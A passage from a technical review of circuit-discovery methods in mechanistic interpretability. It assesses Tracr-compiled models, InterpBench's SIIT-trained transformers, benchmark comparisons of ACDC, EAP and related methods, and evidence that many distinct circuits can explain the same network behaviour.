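- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should be as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it.
- **Independence.** After the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's performance on an input should reveal nothing about how well the full model does on it.
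- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should change its performance more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to the circuits for X-Proportion and Reverse and to four circuits from trained transformers. Of those four, one completes a sentence with the name "Mary", one completes a range of years with a later year, one continues a repeated sequence (induction), and one fills in variable names in Python documentation (docstring).

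| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion and Reverse | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | unclear |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper's main table lists the circuit as minimal, while its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges had a significant effect.

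The compiled circuits' perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi and colleagues counted the equivalence test as a pass without running it, because a compiled circuit gives exactly the same output as the full model, so neither can outperform the other. Passing the independence test means only that they found no significant relationship, which is easier with little data. They did not measure how often an incorrect circuit would pass. A simple way to check would be to delete a necessary edge from a compiled circuit and repeat the tests.

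The failures of the trained circuits are more informative. The induction circuit beat the full model on only 3% of inputs, and even the circuit for Mary and John, the best of the four, beat it on only 24%. Removing about half of the edges in the later-year circuit, or about 20% of those in the Mary and John circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

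The kind of ablation mattered here too. With resample ablation, but not with zero ablation, ablating the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating the circuit alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Why success on compiled models is weak evidence

Finding the right edges in a Tracr model is unusually easy. Most weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so no two features share a neuron the way cats and cars do in InceptionV1. If a component doesn't read a variable, changing that variable has no effect on it. This is why ACDC could find both circuits with zero ablation at any threshold. In a trained network, most edges have some small effect, and researchers have to decide which effects are small enough to ignore.

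Compiled weights are so regular that another network can learn to recover programs from them. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to reconstruct RASP programs from the weights of Tracr-compiled transformers. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. No similar general method exists for trained transformers.

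A perfect score on Tracr's compiled models can be a poor guide to how well a method works on a trained model such as GPT-2 small. ACDC, Edge Pruning and the edge version of head importance scoring have all recovered X-Proportion and Reverse perfectly with a matching reference. Bhaskar and colleagues compared ACDC, Edge Pruning and edge attribution patching, which is nearly the same as the third method, on GPT-2 small. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and each circuit contained about 3.4% of the model's edges. The KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, which is 0 when the two are identical, was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching.

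A method's failure on a compiled model can also be misleading. In Reverse, a head copies one token from one position, and Tracr's scaling by 100 gives that position nearly all the attention. Changing the position information slightly then has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient for that information is close to zero, even though deleting it would ruin the answer. This is the saturation problem again, usually in a more extreme form than in a trained network. A gradient method could miss the edge carrying the position information in Reverse and still work well on ordinary heads.

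Lindner and colleagues recommend treating these tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also tried to make the models more realistic by freezing the compiled weights and training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. X-Proportion still worked almost perfectly with 6 dimensions instead of 14. An 8-dimension version had discarded the tokens a, b and c, which the program doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions, much as trained networks store features.

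But compression can also change the algorithm. Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts numbers by calculating where each one should go. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original had stored each target position as a category with its own dimension, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. To make a test model more realistic without losing the known answer, training must also enforce the intended circuit, as InterpBench does.

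## InterpBench: circuits trained into realistic transformers

The Tracr compiler can guarantee that a transformer implements a given algorithm, but the weights it produces are mostly zero. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained ordinary transformers by gradient descent to carry out Tracr's programs, with each step in a component chosen in advance. The resulting weights look like those of other trained networks, and researchers still know which circuit to expect.

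### Training by swapping activations

The training method extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. IIT trains a network to pass the kind of test that Lepori and colleagues ran on a finished network, in which they changed an intermediate variable and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

Suppose an algorithm adds three numbers by computing a + b first and then adding c. On the input 1, 2, 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. On the input 4, 5, 7, the intermediate sum is 9. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the first input, the base, but replaces the intermediate sum with its value on the second input, the source. The algorithm then adds c = 3 from the base to 9 and returns 12.

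To train this algorithm into a network, researchers choose a component to hold a + b, such as one attention head. They run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the head's activation with its activation on 4, 5, 7. The output should then be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, and training reduces the difference between the actual output and 12. If the head held b + c instead, the swap would give 1 + (5 + 7) = 13, so training would change the network.

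### What the unmatched components can do

IIT never swaps the components that have no counterpart in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues illustrate why this is a problem using the function 3x + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can pass every IIT test while the other two nodes still affect its output.

For example, suppose the network adds up three nodes that compute

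A = 3x, B = x, C = 2 − x

The sum is always 3x + 2. At x = 2, it is 6 + 2 + 0 = 8. The researchers have matched A to the step "3x". If they keep the input at x = 2 but give A its value from x = 5, the network returns 15 + 2 + 0 = 17, as the algorithm would. But if they instead give B its value from x = 5, the network returns 6 + 5 + 0 = 11, although B has no role in the reference circuit. A discovery method that included B would therefore be marked wrong against the reference circuit, even though B does affect the network's output.

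Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) also swaps unmatched components and requires the answer to stay the same. The network above would fail, because swapping B changes the answer from 8 to 11.

SIIT combines three losses. Let H be the algorithm, N the network, b the base input, s the source input and y the correct answer for b. N(b; U ← s) is the network's output on b when component U is set to the value it has when the network runs on s, and ℓ measures the difference between two outputs.

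| Loss | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | ℓ(H(b; V ← s), N(b; V′ ← s)) | swapping a variable V in the algorithm and the matching component V′ in the network gives the same output |
| Strictness | ℓ(y, N(b; U ← s)) | swapping an unmatched component U leaves the answer correct |
| Behaviour | ℓ(y, N(b)) | the network gives the correct answer without any swap |

Gupta and colleagues gave the interchange and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. They trained each main model until it passed both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs.

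### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which use Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The tasks include spotting spam keywords, removing repeated tokens and the X-Proportion task. The remaining model uses a simplified version of the circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 small for identifying the indirect object in sentences about Mary and John. The main evaluation covered 16 of the Tracr-based models.

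The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr's usually have one or two. Gupta and colleagues assigned each head in the program to a random head in the same layer, which leaves spare heads that a discovery method should reject.

InterpBench's weights are more realistic than Tracr's. For one weight matrix in the X-Proportion model, the KL divergence between the weight distribution and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr version. But networks with similar weight distributions can compute in very different ways.

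Gupta and colleagues therefore also ran ACDC at many thresholds and ablated the nodes it rejected. The SIIT models' resulting accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 with those of normally trained networks, compared with 0.57 for the Tracr models. This is better evidence of realism, although it comes from only five tasks.

### Is the intended circuit really there?

Under resample ablation, swapping any component of the circuit changed the answer every time in 11 of the 16 main models. In 12 of the 16, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, and the largest effect of such a component in any main model was 9%. In models trained with IIT alone, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

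This result is close to guaranteed, because training continued until the models passed a test using the same kind of swap. Other types of ablation provide a more independent check. The table shows the results for some of the models. "Largest effect" is the share of answers that changed when the researchers ablated the most influential component outside the circuit.

| Task | Largest effect, mean ablation | Largest effect, zero ablation | Accuracy with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated |
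|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens so far that are "x" | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With zero ablation, at least one component outside the circuit mattered in eight of the 16 models. In the model for opening and closing tokens, zeroing any one of half the outside components changed at least 75% of the answers. The spam detector reversed the expected pattern, since zeroing its circuit components one at a time changed no answers, while zeroing an outside component could change 10% of them.

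Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Both could be right, because the strictness loss requires only that swapping an unmatched component has no effect. A spare head could therefore output 5 on every input, and later layers could depend on that 5. Resample and mean ablation would leave the 5 in place, while zero ablation would remove it. The spare head would then be like the position edge in X-Proportion.

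Constant outputs can't explain the results in the last column of the table, because mean ablation preserves them. Ablating all the outside components at once reduced accuracy below 90% in nine of the 16 models, even though ablating them individually had very little effect. The zero for X-Proportion is partly due to strict scoring, which counts an answer as wrong if it moves by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, accuracy was 84%, but an error of 0.25 is large because the correct answers are proportions between 0 and 1.

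Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many nodes at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. Another possibility is that the spare components back each other up. Training swapped only one of them at a time, so two spare heads could carry the same useful information, and swapping either one would change nothing. Giving all the outside components their values from the *same* other input would help distinguish these explanations, because their activations would form a combination that really occurs but no backup would remain.

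The reference circuits can also include unnecessary components. In the model that copies its input, at least one component of the intended circuit had no measurable effect under resample or mean ablation. A method would lose points for leaving it out, even though doing so would be reasonable.

### Five discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models and calculated the area under the ROC curve for edges. ACDC did well, so they compared each of the other methods with it. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model. A value of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

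| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the node version of subnetwork probing. Its lead over subnetwork probing was clearer than in Conmy and colleagues' earlier tests. But to score the node version, Gupta and colleagues counted every edge between two selected nodes as part of the circuit, a conversion that had lowered subnetwork probing's scores on Tracr models. The edge version doesn't need this conversion, and ACDC beat it only very slightly.

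InterpBench concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the difference between them was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference. ACDC was also not the best method on every model. It did worse than every other method except EAP on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters.

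### The methods or the training?

Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models. They suggest that this is why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC, which measures the effects of interventions directly. The gradients may be small because training continued until the models passed every swap.

Small gradients can explain a poor ranking only if they are small by different amounts, since dividing every edge's score by 1,000 would leave the edges in the same order. This could easily happen with the cross-entropy loss that EAP used on the classification tasks. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999, the gradient at that answer's logit has a size of 0.0001. At a probability of 0.99, the size is 0.01, so that input would count a hundred times as much in the average. The few inputs with the least certain predictions could therefore determine the ranking.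 Saturation inside the network could distort the scores further by shrinking some and not others.

EAP-IG should be less affected because the network is probably less certain on the blended inputs. EAP's low scores therefore seem to reflect a real weakness of the method, which the training of these models made unusually severe.

The training may also favour ACDC. SIIT defines the circuit as the components whose values matter when swapped between inputs, and ACDC with resample ablation uses nearly the same test to find edges. Ordinary training doesn't build circuits around such a test.

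Later results suggest that EAP's disadvantage depends on the details of the test. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the edges that each method wrongly included or left out on the 16 main models and the Mary-and-John model. EAP averaged 3.61 errors per model and EAP-IG averaged 2.98, a much smaller gap than the 2024 comparison might suggest.

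### Which methods lead now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, includes an InterpBench score alongside tests on four pretrained language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The pretrained models' tasks are to supply a name such as "Mary", do arithmetic, and answer two kinds of multiple-choice question.

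Nobody knows the true circuits in the pretrained models, so MIB measures faithfulness there. It takes a method's circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the network upwards, and resample-ablates everything outside them. It then calculates two scores:

- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (circuit–model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

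Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half of the size range and 1.5 over the other half. The CPR is 1, the same as if every circuit had matched the model, but the CMD is 0.5. The scores differ because a circuit can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for example by leaving out components that weaken that preference. This overshoot improves the CPR but worsens the CMD.

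Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the scores of MIB's original methods and of those that three teams submitted to a competition. The table gives some of the originals:

| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | CMD on GPT-2 small, Mary and John (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
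| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Plain EAP scored slightly higher here than the usual version of EAP-IG, the reverse of the 2024 result. None of the competition entries has an InterpBench score.

The top leaderboard entry at the time, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), averages the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team dropped edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, which gave especially good CMD scores.

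*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since taken first place on the leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, the method draws a circuit size k at random, sets the mask so that its values add up to k, and adjusts a single set of scores to preserve the right answer. This produces one ranking of components that should work at every size, whereas other mask methods need a separate search for each size.

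An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model does, so they don't reproduce its behaviour. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for this and point out that large circuits dominate the score. A random ranking gets about 0.25 only because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the network to all of it.

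*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that most of Matryoshka attribution's lead in CPR over the paper's own method came from overshoot. Across the same 12 model-task combinations, CMD averaged about 0.24 for the paper's method and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. This comparison used circuits of heads and MLP layers, whereas the leaderboard entry used edges. Matryoshka attribution therefore leads at finding components that produce the right answer, but not at reproducing the model's behavior.

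These results can't show which method finds the correct circuit, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness can be higher for the worse of two circuits even in InterpBench models. No method clearly leads on the known circuits. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, a version of their own method, CircuitLasso, had the best average, 2.84 wrong edges, which was only slightly better than EAP-IG. A simpler linear version averaged 3.16 and took a third of EAP-IG's time. Most errors were missed edges rather than false ones.

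Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, report the highest recent AUROCs on models of this kind. They tested two methods on 16 models that they had held out:

- One trains a small network for each transformer to produce a mask that preserves the output. Its median AUROC was 0.950.
- The other trains one graph neural network on many transformers with known circuits, then applies it to new ones. Its median was 0.946.

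Tan and colleagues describe both as competitive with ACDC, EAP-IG and the other established methods, which they reran on the same models, but they don't claim to have found the best method. The graph network had an advantage that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because it learned from labelled circuits in other SIIT models. It may have learned to detect traces of SIIT training, which a normal language model wouldn't have. Its median was still 0.926 when neighbouring edges exchanged no information, so most of its success came from the features of individual edges.

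### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one small algorithm, while a language model uses the same components for a huge number of tasks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on their models may not generalize to larger ones. For example, they did not test sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, because models this small have too few features for the results to mean much.

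Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, tried to make the models more realistic by training several circuits into one transformer. They designed circuits for four simple tasks, two of them about brackets, and checked that SIIT could train each one separately. They then combined circuits, giving them different attention heads but shared MLP layers. They hoped this would produce neurons with several unrelated roles, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

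Such a model would be a harder test. If two tasks share an MLP layer, ablating the layer breaks both, so a method would have to use the connections from the attention heads to tell the circuits apart. But Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether the neurons had several roles. Training can satisfy all three losses by giving each task its own neurons within the shared layer. The known circuit also doesn't specify neurons within the layer, so researchers can't use it to check whether a method has assigned the right neurons to each task.

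The project improved the training in two ways. Anders and Garriga-Alonso were concerned that spare heads could compensate for one another when only one is swapped at a time, so they gave each unmatched component a 50% chance of being swapped in every step, which often swaps several together. They also summed the three losses instead of updating the weights separately for each. Gupta and colleagues used both changes for the 69 models they added later, but their comparison of methods used models trained without them.

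Producing more models is still difficult. Tan and colleagues applied the original SIIT procedure to 30 more TracrBench programs, and only eight of the resulting models passed their check.

### Does success carry over to large models?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. If so, InterpBench would be useful for ruling out methods, even if a high score proved little. The argument is reasonable for errors that would appear in any network, such as a search that cannot handle two connected components. It is weaker for failures caused by how these models were trained. Plain EAP did worst in the 2024 comparison, yet on GPT-2 small its CMD with resample ablation was the same as EAP-IG's.

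High InterpBench scores don't reliably carry over to other models either. EAP with mean ablation had the second-highest InterpBench score in MIB, but on GPT-2 small its CMD was almost ten times that of EAP with resample ablation. Part of this gap may come from searching with mean ablation but testing with resample ablation, a mismatch like the one in Miller and colleagues' analysis of Tracr.

Seth and colleagues tested six algorithms from their toolkit, *CircuitKIT* (2026), on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. EAP and EAP-IG each found 60% of the attention heads in the circuit people had identified by hand, while ACDC found 13%. This nearly reverses the 2024 ranking on InterpBench. However, the comparison covers only one task at one circuit size, and the hand-identified circuit may be wrong.

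Gupta and colleagues' measurements show that the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small is an unreliable reference. Resampling one of its heads changed the answer only 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for a head or MLP layer outside the circuit. Some outside components had larger effects than some inside. (These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which was not part of the original study. Resampling it changed nearly every answer.) In most InterpBench models, the corresponding figures are close to 100% and 0%. A method that works when the two groups' effects are this far apart may fail when they overlap.

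The success of CircuitLasso suggests another way the InterpBench models may be too easy. CircuitLasso records activations and uses regression to find which earlier components best predict each later one, without ablating anything. This can detect that two components carry related information, but not that one uses the other. Lepori and colleagues found networks that contained a variable, such as b², without using it. SIIT trains a model to ignore whatever its unmatched components contain, which may leave few such misleading variables. If so, a method that can't distinguish information a model uses from information it merely contains could score well on InterpBench and make many more mistakes on a language model.

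## Boolean functions: when several circuits pass the same test

Each InterpBench model has an intended circuit because its training rewarded that circuit. An ordinary network could contain several circuits that pass the same tests, and then it would be wrong to call any one of them *the* circuit. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit, and counted how many passed.

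### Two ways to compute XOR

Their main example is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND). Or it could check for "A without B" and "B without A", and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | OR | NAND | OR and NAND both hold | A without B | B without A | Either one holds |
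|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The circuits give the same answer on every input, so ordinary tests can't show which intermediate concepts the network uses, but an interchange intervention can. For example, we can run the network on A = 1, B = 0, but replace one intermediate concept's value with its value from A = 0, B = 1. If the concept is OR, its value is 1 on both inputs, so the answer stays 1. If it is "A without B", its value changes from 1 to 0, and so does the answer. Such interventions also showed which factoring of a² − b² a transformer used.

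### Counting every explanation

The XOR network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two directions.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork with everything else deleted and keeping those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed every way to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading sets a threshold for each neuron, so that activations above it count as 1 and those below it as 0, and the resulting values have to match some gate.

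They then worked in the other direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They counted an assignment of values to neurons as perfect if every interchange intervention produced the answer the formula predicted.

The two searches turned up four kinds of non-uniqueness:

| What can vary | What stays fixed | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
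| the circuit | the behaviour | 85 perfect circuits |
| the reading | the circuit | 536 readings per circuit on average |
| the algorithm | the network | both formulas tested had perfect placements |
| the place | the algorithm | 159 placements for the two formulas together |

This makes more than 45,000 combinations of a circuit and a reading. The total can be this large even when each neuron has only a few possible readings, because the possibilities multiply. If each of the six hidden neurons had three possible readings, independent of the others, there would be 3⁶ = 729 readings.

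A second XOR network of the same size shows where the ambiguity comes from. It had 59 perfect circuits, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of them. One neuron in this circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. With a threshold of 0.321, only its activation for the input (0, 0) counts as 1, so the neuron computes NOR. With a threshold of −0.003, its activation counts as 1 for every input except (1, 1), so it computes NAND. Another neuron in the same layer has the same ambiguity. In 12 of the readings, the first neuron is NAND and the other is NOR, and in the other 12 the roles are swapped.

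Such readings could be two partial descriptions of one fact: each neuron roughly counts how many inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues instead treat them as incompatible explanations. Each neuron has three levels, so a reading that allows only 0 and 1 has to merge two of them. Some of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring each neuron to be read as a logic gate.

The interchange test also narrowed down the algorithms more than the counts suggest. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four fitted this second network. All four depend on the same two facts about the inputs, whether both are 1 and whether at least one is. The two simplest, one using OR and NAND and the other AND and NOR, differ only in which values are labelled 1 and which 0. None of the four uses "A without B". The main remaining uncertainty was the location, since each formula fitted in two to four places.

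### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the searches on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of readings, totaled across each network's circuits, rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The reading counts are underestimates because the search in this experiment skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

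Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The same might happen in language models, since they learn many tasks at once, but they also have far more components, which could allow more explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each and a single output, and found 3,209 perfect circuits there. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole task when joined to the rest of the network, so a network trained on a more realistic task can also have many circuits for it. But the searched part has only 21 connections, compared with about 117,000 in the rest, so any two of the complete circuits would have an IoU of nearly 1.

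### When a stricter test breaks the tie

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With ablated nodes set to 0, either node alone reproduces the output. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, but leaves A and B tied.

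Intervening on single nodes distinguishes the tied circuits. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A still predicts 0. The circuit with only B likewise fails when the researcher sets A to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result, so this stricter test selects the circuit that the preference for small circuits had excluded. If researchers can't run such a test, the paper recommends that they report all the tied circuits ("either pathway suffices") instead of choosing one.

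### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but researchers can run a search many times and compare the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this for a copying task. The model sees five words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and has to supply the sixth. The researchers used five versions of the task that differed only in word frequency, one for each of four frequency bands and one that mixed them. They ran ACDC three times on each version, with new examples every time. Repeating this for five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

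All 75 circuits beat 100 random circuits of the same size. Ablating a circuit left the model with at most 0.44% accuracy. In the four larger models, every circuit on its own kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

The circuits' edges differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average IoU of 0.37. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band overlapped only slightly more, with an average of 0.39, so most of the variation came from the search and the choice of examples rather than from word frequency.

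To test whether the edges found for only one band specifically helped that band, the researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band. The shared edges alone recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But in the four larger models, adding all the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.

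These tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy a word from the prompt or to give an answer it had memorised. In six models, they first confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and memory on MLP layers. The average IoU was 0.79 between circuits for the same mechanism and 0.21 between circuits for different mechanisms, and edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit to the other. This shows that the tests can detect two mechanisms when they exist. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task, with other bands getting 94 to 99% of the benefit.

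Two of the paper's other arguments for a single mechanism are weaker. In the four larger models, swapping the residual stream at the last position between two sequences made the model give the other sequence's answer at least 94% of the time, even when the words came from different bands. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. If so, the swap would transfer the answer regardless of how the model had computed it.

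The paper also reports that pairs of circuits in these models were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy was 88 to 96%, depending on the model, and two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will match in this way on 82% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated. The circuits could therefore be failing on different examples.

### Consistent or specific, but not both

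The copying task was the same throughout, so the results can't show whether the shared edges are specific to copying. Li and Subramani measured both specificity and consistency (how much of a circuit recurs from one example to the next). For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of the examples. They computed the scores with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed backwards through the network.

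The middle column below gives the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The last column gives how much more accuracy a task lost, on average, from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

| Components and method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
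| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent largely because they contain components that every task needs. In Llama 3.2 (3B), the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. For most tasks, ablating the components found only in that task's circuit harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

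The neuron circuits have the opposite problem, in that few of their neurons recur across examples. Even in the model with the fewest neurons, an example's circuit contains about 23,000 of them, and at a rate of 3.9% only about 900 would recur. Some of this variation is expected. Two of the tasks are school science questions, and a question about volcanoes should require different knowledge from one about magnets. The two tasks with the most consistent neurons were Boolean logic and a multiple-choice task about copying colours, where the examples are more alike.

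In Gemma 2 (2B), circuits of sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than circuits of neurons, and about as specific, even though each feature is meant to represent one concept.

### Can anyone claim to have found the mechanism?

Chen and colleagues, who found two nearly separate circuits for supplying "Mary", conclude that a discovered circuit is only one of many valid ones. They extended the search to 20 circuits, which averaged about 930 edges and more than 99% accuracy but shared only 11 edges. If the task had one small mechanism, repeated searches should have kept finding it.

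Some of their results suggest that, for the task as a whole, the searches found something closer to a small core with interchangeable surroundings than to 20 independent mechanisms. The 11 shared edges alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone gave it 87% of the time. Removing any one of these three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers removed all three from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52%. When they banned the three from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They could still find good circuits without these edges for each of the two name orders separately.

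In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that rival circuits for this task don't even behave alike. The study varied seven choices, including the kind of ablation and the performance metric, and obtained circuits from 7,561 combinations of settings. A program turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and 44% placed it in late layers. Their median overlap (IoU) was 0.04, and their behaviour agreed barely more than by chance.

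This is direct evidence against the view that different searches sample equivalent circuits, but much of the disagreement comes from size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, with a median of 200, and a 10-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge one has an IoU with it of only 0.05. A third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and these agreed with one another in about 52% of comparisons, so many of them probably couldn't do the task. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and recorded the behaviour's location only as early, middle or late layers, the disagreement fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits.

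The copying circuits are the best evidence that circuits can have different edges but the same function. They had passed checks on accuracy and necessity, which matters because a circuit that fails at a task can hardly explain it. But they don't show that the model has only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that the model may contain several independent pathways, which only ablating several circuits together could reveal.

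Circuits can also differ without being rival explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Giving 12 neurons their activations from the simpler question about the country often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on their own.

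The neurons' effects mostly added up, which suggests a simple explanation. Suppose the model prefers "Paris" by 3 logits and six neurons can each shift the balance by 1.1. Any three are then enough, so there are 20 smallest sets, although one sentence describes them all. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. (Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results.)

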